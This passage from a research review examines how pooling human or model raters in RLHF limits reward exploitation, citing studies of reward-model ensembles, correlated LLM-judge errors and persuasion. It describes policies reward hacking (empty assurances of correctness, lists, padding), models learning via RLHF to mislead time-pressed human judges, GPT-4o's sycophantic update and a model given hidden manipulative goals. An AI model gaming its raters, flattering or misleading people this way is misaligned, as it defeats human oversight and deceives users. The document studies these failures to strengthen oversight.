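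If errors are more correlated between some pairs of raters than others, ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. Suppose 20 raters come from four contractors, five from each, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 within a contractor and zero between contractors. The 20 raters then count as 4.8 independent raters, while four raters, one from each contractor, count as 4.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models that labeled the same items. The nine were therefore worth 2.2 independent models, and no panel with the same average correlation could be worth more than about 2.6, however large it was. For people, Kohli estimated that ten labels per item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. This correlation is probably too low, because Kohli used the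 majority label of 100 people as the right answer, so a mistake that most people make would have counted as correct.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The effective number of raters measures how precise a pooled score is, but not how often a majority vote picks the better response. The classic result on majority votes is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it assumes that every voter has the same chance, above one half, of choosing the better of two options, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes) and approaches 100%. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority is right 68% of the time with five voters, 83% with 21 and 98% with 101.

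Voters who never meet can still violate the independence condition, because the same things can influence them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts, and heat or noise in the room as examples. Raters all read the same response, usually under the same instructions, so a confident tone that misleads one of them will probably mislead others.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves what happens in this case. Let S stand for everything the raters have in common when they judge a particular comparison, and let p(S) be each rater's chance of being right given S. Once S is fixed, the raters' remaining errors are independent, so in a very large pool the share of correct votes settles at p(S). The majority is then right if p(S) is above one half and wrong if it is below. So the chance that an unlimited pool gets a comparison wrong is

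P(p(S) < ½)

Two invented pools show how much this matters. In the first, one comparison in ten contains an exploit, and raters are right 35% of the time on those and 85% of the time on the rest. In the second, half the comparisons are easy and half are hard, and raters are right 95% of the time on the easy ones and 65% of the time on the hard ones. Both pools have an average accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.14 between two raters' errors.

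| Raters | First pool, exploit comparisons | First pool, all comparisons | Second pool, all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 24% | 90.0% | 88.2% |
| 11 | 15% | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| 21 | 8% | 90.8% | 96.1% |
| 101 | 0.1% | 90.0% | over 99.9% |

In the first pool, accuracy peaks at 11 raters and then falls, because the majority in a larger pool is more likely to be wrong about the exploit. In the second, correlation only slows the majority's progress toward 100%. The formula for the effective number gives the same figure for both pools. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes this as a general problem, since voters' accuracy and the correlation between pairs of voters do not determine how often the majority is right.

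The first pool gets worse if training makes the exploit more common. Once exploits appear in 30% of comparisons, an unlimited pool and a single rater are both right 70% of the time. Above 30%, the single rater does better.

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) describes an older model, by Boland, Proschan and Tong, in which the common influence is an opinion leader who is exactly as competent as the voters and whom they sometimes copy. Suppose that voters and leader are each right 80% of the time and that each voter copies the leader with probability 0.3. When the leader is wrong, each voter is still right with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, so the majority of a large enough electorate is right anyway. If voters copy the leader with probability 0.4, that figure drops to 48%. The majority of a very large electorate is then wrong whenever the leader is, which is 20% of the time, so the electorate is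 no more accurate than one voter. A misleading example in the instructions given to all raters might have much the same effect.

To preserve Condorcet's conclusion, some theorists assume only that votes are independent once their common causes are fixed. The theorem then requires voters to be right more often than not under every combination of those causes, including misleading ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this requirement almost never plausible. It still expects larger groups to do better in general, but rejects the idea that huge ones are infallible.

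### Searching for overrated responses

Juries don't usually face cases designed to mislead them, but training favors whatever responses raters overrate. In a simple model of this, the policy writes K responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest pooled score. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) compares this kind of selection to choosing an archer for a competition after each has taken one trial shot. If enough poor archers try, one of them will probably hit the bull's-eye by luck.

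Afrin and Shihab prove that the largest pooled error among the K responses is, on average, at most

√(2v ln K)

where v is the variance left after pooling. They assume that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with variance v. In symbols, the average of e^(tz) is at most e^(t²v/2) for every number t, where z is the pooled error of one response. The proof takes three steps:

1. For a positive t, e^(t × largest error) is one of the K terms e^(tz), so it is at most their sum, and its average is at most K × e^(t²v/2).
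2. The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponential. Taking logarithms therefore gives t × (average largest error) ≤ ln K + t²v/2.
3. Dividing by t gives a limit of (ln K)/t + tv/2, which is smallest at t = √(2 ln K / v), where it equals √(2v ln K).

With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.25, the limits are:

| Responses searched (K) | One rater | Five raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|
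| 4 | 1.67 | 1.05 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| 4,096 | 4.08 | 2.58 | 2.04 |
| 16.8 million | 5.77 | 3.65 | 2.88 |

An unlimited pool halves the figure at K = 64, from 2.88 to 1.44. With the same pool, raising K to 64⁴, or 16.8 million, brings it back to 2.88.

The exponent 4 is the effective number of raters. Pooling divides the variance by that number, and raising K to the same power multiplies ln K by it, so the two effects cancel. Five raters are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, so a search over 64^2.5 = 32,768 responses cancels the benefit of pooling them. With ρ = 0.25, no number of raters can offset a search over more than 64^4 ≈ 16.8 million responses, whereas with independent errors a developer could offset any increase in search by hiring more raters.

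Pooling also changes which errors the search finds. Shared error accounts for a quarter of the variance that the search can use with one rater, 63% with five, and 87% with twenty. As the pool grows, a larger proportion of the selected response's overrating comes from weaknesses its raters share.

RLHF usually adjusts a policy gradually instead of picking one winner from a list, but a similar calculation applies. If pooled errors follow a bell curve with variance v and are unrelated to quality, training raises the ideal policy's average error from 0 to v/λ, where λ is the strength of the KL penalty. At λ = 0.5, the average error is 2 with one rater (v = 1) and 0.5 with an unlimited pool (v = 0.25). Reducing λ to 0.125 brings the unlimited pool's average error back to 2.

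### Where the bound is only an upper limit

The largest error is usually smaller than the limit the formula gives. If the 64 errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest averages about 2.3 with one rater, compared with a limit of 2.88. The two figures converge only as K becomes very large. The gap is wider when the responses resemble one another, because 64 near-identical drafts give the policy little more chance of a lucky score than one draft does.

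The response with the highest score often isn't the one with the largest error, because the score also depends on quality. Suppose quality varies among the 64 responses as much as one rater's errors do, again along a bell curve. With one rater, the top-scoring response's quality and error both average about 1.7. With an unlimited pool of raters, its average quality rises to 2.1 and its average error falls to 0.5. The best of the 64 responses has an average quality of 2.3, so choosing by one rater's scores loses about 0.7 points of quality compared with choosing the best response.

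Afrin and Shihab's limit on this loss is twice the limit on the largest error. The winner has the highest pooled score, so it can be worse than the best response by at most the amount its error exceeds the best response's. That difference is at most the gap between the largest and smallest errors. With K = 64 and one rater, the limit is 5.77, about eight times the actual loss in the example. In the paper's simulations with normally distributed errors, the loss never exceeded 12% of its limit.

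In this model, more search always improves quality on average, even though it also increases the error. But in experiments that Afrin and Shihab cite, with a large reward model standing in for human judgment, quality rose at first and then fell as optimization continued. The bell curve rules out responses that have an enormous error and that raters hardly ever see before training. An exploit can be such a response, and measuring the variance on ordinary responses would not reveal it.

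The proof has a similar gap for a policy that keeps learning from its scores. The limits still hold when each new response depends on earlier scores, as long as the errors still average zero and are no more spread out than before, whatever the earlier responses and scores were. Afrin and Shihab note that repeated training can violate this condition by moving the policy toward responses that raters misjudge. The formula therefore describes one round of search better than a long training run.

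### The identification limit

To use these formulas, a developer needs to know ρ for the raters' errors, but cannot calculate it from the ratings alone. Nearly all raters give good responses high scores, so their scores would be correlated even if their errors were not. Separating the correlation due to errors from the correlation due to quality requires knowing the quality of each response.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the ratings can get around this. Take any quantity h that varies from response to response and averages zero. Add it to quality and subtract it from the shared error:

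quality + h, shared error − h

Every rating stays the same, so we cannot tell from the five scores of 8 whether Exploit C deserved them. Ferrara and colleagues proved this for comparisons, and the argument here extends it to numerical scores. Adding raters does not help, because their scores would also fit both explanations.

Disagreement among raters can't reveal shared error either. If all raters use the scale in the same way, the average squared distance between their scores and the mean score is

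σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J

The average disagreement among raters depends only on rater-specific error, whose variance is σ²(1 − ρ). If that variance is 0.75 in a pool of five, the average disagreement is 0.6. But the variance of the pooled error rises with the shared variance. It is 0.15 if there is no shared error, 0.4 if the shared variance is 0.25, and 2.4 if the shared variance is 2.25.

A developer who discards comparisons that raters disagree on may therefore keep the ones they all get wrong. Disagreement is still useful for finding ambiguous prompts or raters who use the scale differently. Some statistical methods estimate shared error from ratings alone, but they rely on assumptions about its structure that the ratings can't confirm.

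To measure shared error without such assumptions, a developer needs a check from outside the pool, such as a program that tests an answer or an expert with more time. Subtracting the check's score from each rater's score also subtracts the check's error from all of them, so random errors in the check look exactly like shared error. If the raters have σ = 1 and ρ = 0.25, and the check's errors have a variance of 0.25, the raters' errors will appear to have a variance of 1.25 and a correlation of 0.4. The developer would conclude that no pool could count as more than 2.5 independent raters, when the true limit is 4.

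Two separate checks can correct this. The developer calculates every rater's errors once against each check, then takes the covariance between the two sets of results. Each check's noise appears in only one set, so on average it adds nothing to the covariance. This works only if the checks' errors are unrelated to each other and to the raters' errors. As with gold items, a check that has the same weakness as the raters hides the shared error. Afrin and Shihab warn against treating two closely related language models as independent checks.

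### Which exploits pooling removes

Whether pooling removes an exploit depends on how much of the error on that kind of response is in the 1/J term rather than the term that remains. Exploit A won under the mean of five scores, but a larger pool would dilute Rater 1's error. If no other rater made the same error, the exploit would lose once the pool had ten raters.

If 60% of a much larger population would fall for Exploit B, a majority vote becomes more likely to pick it as the pool grows. The probabilities are the same as in the example of Condorcet's theorem, except that the majority is choosing the wrong answer.

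With averaged scores, the outcome depends on how the shared error compares with the loss of quality. Suppose a response with an exploit is one point worse than an honest response, and raters score the honest response accurately. On the exploit response, raters share an error of either 0.6 or 1.4 points, and their individual errors follow a bell curve with variance 0.75.

| Raters | Exploit wins, shared error 0.6 | Exploit wins, shared error 1.4 |
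|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 68% |
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 20 | 2% | 98% |

Adding raters removes the exploit if the raters' shared error raises its score by less than the exploit lowers quality, and ensures that it wins if the shared error is larger. A policy can write many variants of an exploit, and with a large pool, training will favor the variants for which the shared error exceeds the loss in quality. Adding raters with the same weakness would not change this, but adding raters who find the exploit unconvincing would lower the shared error.

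## Experiments with panels and ensembles of model raters

How much pooling can help depends on how strongly raters' errors are correlated, and measuring this with human raters is expensive. Most experiments have therefore used models as raters. Models are cheaper, researchers can rerun them on the same items to check a result, and a policy can be optimized much further against them than against people. One early experiment searched through 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, a total of 12.5 million responses, which is far more than people could practically score.

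Experiments with model raters probably understate how well panels of people would work, though, because models seem to share more errors than people do. Developers train them on much of the same public text, and often on other models' outputs. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth about twice as many independent votes as nine model labels.

### Ensembles of reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which a large reward model stood in for human judgment. The researchers optimized responses against small reward models and checked whether the large model's scores eventually fell. When they optimized by picking the best of many responses, scoring each response by the lowest score in an ensemble, or by the mean with a penalty for disagreement, prevented any fall. The plain mean did not prevent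 it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and penalized-mean rules reduced the fall but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons and were less optimistic. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data. This let them build some ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onward and others whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

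The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But two models from different pretraining runs, each picking the best of 16 responses, chose different ones more than half the time. RLHF made them disagree more. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons was therefore a poor guide to which responses it would overrate under optimization.

Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a median or minimum across several reward models is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this with a small training penalty that pulled the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

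In a test on Reddit summaries, the largest reward models picked the best of several candidates, and a still larger reward model compared each pick with a summary by the original policy. The pick won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with an ensemble whose members also differed in pretraining. The rule for combining scores mattered less, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

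Some exploits persisted with every ensemble. After training for helpfulness, the policy wrote about half of its answers as lists. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the source. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

About 8% of the responses that people preferred were lists, the same share as among rejected responses, so the human raters had shown no preference for lists. The reward models seem to have shared the same error on responses unlike those in their training data, so a larger pool of people would probably not have prevented it. The raters did slightly prefer longer summaries, and training greatly exaggerated that preference.

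These results also cast doubt on the split-half test that Bai and colleagues used to detect overfitting. Both reward models in that test started from models pretrained on the same data, which Eisenstein and colleagues argue could hide some of the overfitting.

### Training against a crowd of raters

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used language models directly as raters instead of training an ensemble of reward models on one set of human judgments. A 4-billion-parameter model answered grade-school math problems, and a rater read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log of the probability the rater gave to "Yes".

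At first, with the policy acting as its own rater, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly the accuracy of a version trained on the true answers. With further training, the reward continued to rise but accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer had to be right, or repeated the final answer over and over.

The researchers then averaged the rewards given by the policy itself and three models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy again collapsed late in training. The policy had found templates that most of the four raters approved.

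This happened even though averaging logarithms gives a dissenting rater a lot of influence. If three raters assign 99% probability to "Yes" and the fourth assigns 1%, the average probability is 75%, but the averaged logarithms correspond to only 31%. A policy could not earn close to the maximum reward while one rater confidently rejected its answers.

Giving the rater correct answers helped much more than adding raters. When the researchers showed the rater the correct answer on 10% of the training prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The policy couldn't rely on empty assurances that its answer was correct if the rater sometimes knew the answer. Mathematics is an easy case for this remedy because its answers are readily available and indisputable. The experiment also tested only small raters and one panel of four.

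### How similar models' mistakes are

The collapse suggests that models from different developers share weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by comparing 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

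When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. In the regression that Kim and colleagues fitted to the first set of questions, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both get wrong. Replacing weak raters with strong ones may therefore make a panel more accurate but less diverse.

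Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so raw agreement exaggerates how similar they are. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

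The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the options. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than this. The researchers calculated agreement from the probabilities the models gave to each option, and found that similarity rose with capability.

Model raters also favor models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models rate the answers of 39 others without access to the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 67%, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

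A policy rated by a similar model would earn reward for mistakes the two share, and it might lose reward by improving. Kim and colleagues found that model raters tended to overestimate models less accurate than themselves and underestimate more accurate ones, because a rater marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is different.

Panels of stronger models show the same pattern. Kohli's nine raters, which came from seven developers and included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labeled 1,000 natural language inference items. All nine agreed on 319 items, and 29 of those labels contradicted the human majority. Independent raters with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Rewording the prompt had little effect on the correlation between errors, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46.

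Some of these "errors" may be defensible answers to ambiguous items that people disagreed on. But the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent raters on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, 20 of them open. The models approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite a common misconception. They treated each vote as a hidden score that falls above or below a cutoff, and estimated the correlations between models' hidden scores. The average correlation between open models from different families was about 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that didn't.

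These figures are correlations between the models' hidden scores, so they look higher than Kohli's, which are correlations between errors. If two models are each right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.6 between their hidden scores corresponds to about 0.37 between their errors, close to Kohli's 0.39. In Li and Hai's simplest model, an unlimited panel of such raters would still be wrong 14% of the time, compared with 20% for a single rater. Asking one model three times helped almost not at all, because its answers were nearly always the same.

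### What better aggregation recovers

Giving more accurate raters more weight might make up for part of this correlation. Kohli tested this on three sets of inference items and on RewardBench. The weighted vote had an unusual advantage because its weights were based on the correct labels of other items in the same dataset.

| Accuracy (%) | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
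| Best single rater | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Majority of nine | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Accuracy-weighted vote | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Predicted for independent raters | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction for independent raters. The Dawid-Skene procedure did worse than the majority vote on MNLI, probably because it counted shared errors as evidence of accuracy. A third method, which chose weights to cancel correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

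On three of the four datasets, the best single rater beat the whole panel. A developer needs known answers to identify that rater, and a policy trained against it alone would have only one rater's weaknesses to exploit. Kohli's test involved no training, so it doesn't show that one good rater would be safer to train against than nine.

Even with newer models, a majority vote can do worse than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

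Afrin and Shihab tested aggregating raters' scores when a policy searches for high scores. A very small model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school mathematics problems, and five model raters scored them. The researchers ran every possible panel, from single raters to all five, so that differences between panel sizes could not come from which raters were included.

Compared with single raters, the panel of five reduced the overrating of the chosen answer by 0.107 on the calibrated score scale and chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often. But no rule chose correct answers reliably more often than the plain mean. For 44 of the 120 test problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct. Of these 44, the mean picked a correct answer for 12, the best single rater for 9, and the minimum and the penalized mean for 13 each, so every rule missed at least 31. Differences this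 small between the rules could easily be chance.

The audit covered one task and a model that solved only 3% of the problems, so it could not have detected a small advantage for any rule. Its results suggest that ensembling makes scores more accurate faster than it improves the chosen answers.

Li and Hai set the number of approvals each panel required according to the relative cost of approving something bad and rejecting something good. Even when they treated raters' errors as independent, this reduced the average cost by about 13% compared with majority voting. Accounting for the measured correlations reduced it by another 3 points. A developer who considers rewarding an exploit worse than missing a good answer could likewise require more than a bare majority, although the policy would then lose some good answers that a few raters dislike.

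### One vote per family

When several raters are versions of the same model, counting them all equally gives that model too much influence. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 models from eight families on questions about images. The correlation between two models' results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. On the main benchmark, the 17 were equivalent to about 2.9 independent models. Five belonged to the Qwen2.5 family, and together they could outvote better models.

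Bugaud's remedy is a vote in two stages, both weighted by accuracy. The models in each family first vote on an answer, and then the families vote. On the 2.5% of questions where the best model was right and the ordinary weighted vote was wrong, the two-stage vote was right 26% of the time.

The ordinary vote scored 0% by definition, though, because Bugaud selected the questions it got wrong. On the much larger group that both the best model and the ordinary vote got right, family voting lost 1.5 points. Across all the questions, the gains and losses roughly cancelled. A version that gave stronger families more weight gained 0.5 points on this benchmark but lost 0.6 on one that required reading text in images. There, two families had members that were right less than half the time, and the Qwen2.5 models were the best at reading text. A gentler method that reduces each model's weight according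 to the size of its family gained 0.2 to 0.3 points on all three benchmarks.

A model's developer is also an unreliable guide to which other models share its errors. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same developer had an average error correlation of about 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 for models from different developers, and the three most similar pairs were all from different developers. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven developers reduced the panel from the equivalent of 2.2 independent raters to 1.9. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had publicly described a connection. It is safer to measure which raters err together on items with known answers.

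The equivalent for human raters would be one vote per contractor or training group. This could stop a large contractor from dominating the results, but it would give a careless contractor the same influence as a careful one.

### What carries over to people

The limit on pooling doesn't depend on the raters being models, and Rentschler and Roberts themselves compare their result to polling people.

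The measured correlations should not be applied directly to people. Kohli's human estimate comes from drawing ten labels per item from the pooled answers of 100 annotators, as if they were interchangeable, so it describes a panel chosen at random from that crowd. Raters hired by one contractor and trained from the same handbook could be more alike. The items were also short, with fixed labels, whereas RLHF raters usually judge open-ended answers.

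Open-ended work is harder to study even with models, because researchers lack a trusted measure of quality. Afrin and Shihab set aside two models from different families to measure quality, and the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

Goel and colleagues found that model raters favor answers from models that make the same mistakes they do. People probably share fewer mistakes with the policy, which is itself a language model, though none of these experiments tested that. This may give them an advantage over model raters. But developers usually train a reward model on people's judgments, and the policy can exploit that model's errors too. The ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment rewarded lists that the human raters had not preferred, so a developer who recruits a more varied pool of people would still have to check the reward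 model separately.

Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation among the nine models would make them equivalent to 3.5 independent raters, up from 2.2. Panels that mix people and models might achieve this, but Kohli leaves open whether they would.

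## Which weaknesses human raters share

Pooling cancels an error only if the other raters don't make it too. Some weaknesses probably affect nearly all raters, such as having too little time to check an answer or being unable to see the steps behind it. Others vary with language, age or training, and a rater's tastes and gaps in knowledge may be unique to them. Researchers have studied these weaknesses in separate experiments with different measures, so their sizes are only roughly comparable.

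### Too little time to check

The most direct evidence on hurried raters comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks with known right answers and had people judge the models' work from before and after training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

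For the questions, the reward came from a reward model trained either on people's judgments of such arguments or on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the researchers rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which hardly anyone could read in that time. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

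Training raised people's approval by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the questions and by 14.3 on the programs, but the share of correct outputs hardly changed. The people also became worse judges:

| Task and reward | Error rate of judgments | Wrong outputs that one person approves | Wrong outputs that a majority of five would approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 33% → 77% |
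| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 44% → 84% |
| Programs, simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 16% → 46% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it, assuming that people judge independently and that every wrong output is equally convincing. On those assumptions, a majority of five would have caught more wrong answers than one person before training, but fewer after training on the questions. Some outputs probably fool almost everyone and others almost no one, so the true figures for a majority are likely to be closer to those for one person.

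The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the people judging the questions and for 90% of those judging programs. Chance alone would give about half, so a few gullible people did not cause the rise. The raters also tried at least as hard with the trained model, using the full three minutes on the questions for both models and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. But the trained model invented more plausible evidence, kept its arguments consistent, and wrote programs that were harder to read. People then relied on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

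In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training set-up may explain much of this. The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. When the critics supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training against the Chatbot Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

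The critics reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The original outputs did mislead people who had the passage in front of them. The critique mainly casts doubt on how often ordinary RLHF would produce such outputs. A policy seems most likely to learn to persuade its judge when it can't find the right answer and the judge can't check.

If a model searches the web, runs tools or reasons at length, and raters see only its final answer, the raters all lack the same information. Hiring more of them would not supply it. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the error more time would remove. But the right answers to their questions came from small groups of people working without a time limit, so careful readers could evidently find them.

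### Agreement with the rater's own view

People also tend to favour answers that agree with them. In the comparisons that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed, the gap between the more and less agreeable responses was large in some datasets and close to zero in others. An episode at OpenAI suggests that a pool of users with many different opinions does not solve the problem.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, changes to memory, and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main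 reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

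OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier post on the episode, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. It adds that 500 million people, across every culture, used ChatGPT each week. Few paid rater pools could be as varied, but OpenAI has not published how many of these users supplied ratings, and those who did may not be typical. The post calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report a version trained without the new signal.

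Having many raters did not help because users who disagree with each other can still share a preference for being agreed with. Suppose half of all users support a proposal and half oppose it. A model that always supports it pleases only half of them, so their opinions cancel out. But users rate replies to their own messages, so a model can please everyone by agreeing with each user in turn.

If a stranger rates the reply instead of the user, most of the advantage of agreeing with the user should disappear, because a stranger who holds the opposite view has no reason to reward the agreement. Favoring replies that agree with one's own views is therefore an error that raters share when users rate their own conversations, but a mostly rater-specific one when strangers rate them. Strangers may still favor a warm and supportive tone.

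Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has made production systems mislead people, but doubt that training on paid raters' judgments does so to the same degree.

### Confident, long and dense answers

Wen and colleagues list assertive, flattering and wordy answers among the flawed responses that people are known to approve. A persuasion study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, helps to separate confidence from the amount said. It included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

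The AI systems moved opinions about 13.9 points more than an unrelated chat did. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes, moved them 8.3 points more. The AI systems averaged 294 words per message and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, its advantage disappeared.

Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, since their sense that the other party had "lied or made things up" had a correlation of only 0.05 with its share of inaccurate claims. A rater reading a long answer full of specific claims is probably no better at spotting the inaccurate ones, although the study did not pay anyone to judge accuracy.

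Confident wording did not explain the AI's advantage. The AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, though they also hedged less. The study therefore gives stronger evidence for length and density as human weaknesses than for tone. The evidence for formatting is weaker still, because the raters in Eisenstein and colleagues' data did not prefer the lists that the trained policy came to overuse.

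A changed opinion is not always a mistake, because some of the claims were true and relevant. But the AI's effect faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again five to ten months later. RLHF raters usually judge a response right after reading it, when such effects are strongest.

### How much susceptibility varies between people and countries

Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants into 49 subgroups by demographic, political and psychological traits. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of them and ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. It was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and still 5.4 among those who knew more. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how far each subgroup's opinions moved in total. The study used proposals about UK policy, and all participants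 had chosen to take part in an online survey.

Results from one country may not apply elsewhere. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health, and in some conversations they also told it to use manipulative tactics. People's beliefs and choices changed, but the effects differed significantly between countries and between topics. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, so a developer can't estimate how far people in another country will be misled just by counting the tactics in a model's answers.

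Differences between groups also appear in ordinary rating work. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) studied three datasets of English Wikipedia comments, with about ten people labeling each comment. The table gives the percentage of comments that each group marked as a personal attack, as aggressive or as toxic.

| Groups | Personal attack | Aggressive | Toxic |
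|---|---|---|---|
| Men / women | 16.0 / 18.7 | 17.7 / 21.4 | 12.1 / 16.4 |
| Under 30 / over 30 | 15.8 / 18.5 | 17.8 / 20.9 | 12.5 / 15.1 |
| Without / with a bachelor's degree | 17.6 / 15.8 | 20.3 / 17.6 | 15.2 / 12.6 |
| Native / non-native English speakers | 20.0 / 14.4 | 23.2 / 16.1 | 16.9 / 11.8 |

The gaps are in the same direction on all three tasks. The researchers then measured how often each person matched the majority, separately for comments the majority had marked and those it had not, which gave six tests for each trait. Age had a significant effect in all six, language in five, gender in four and education in none.

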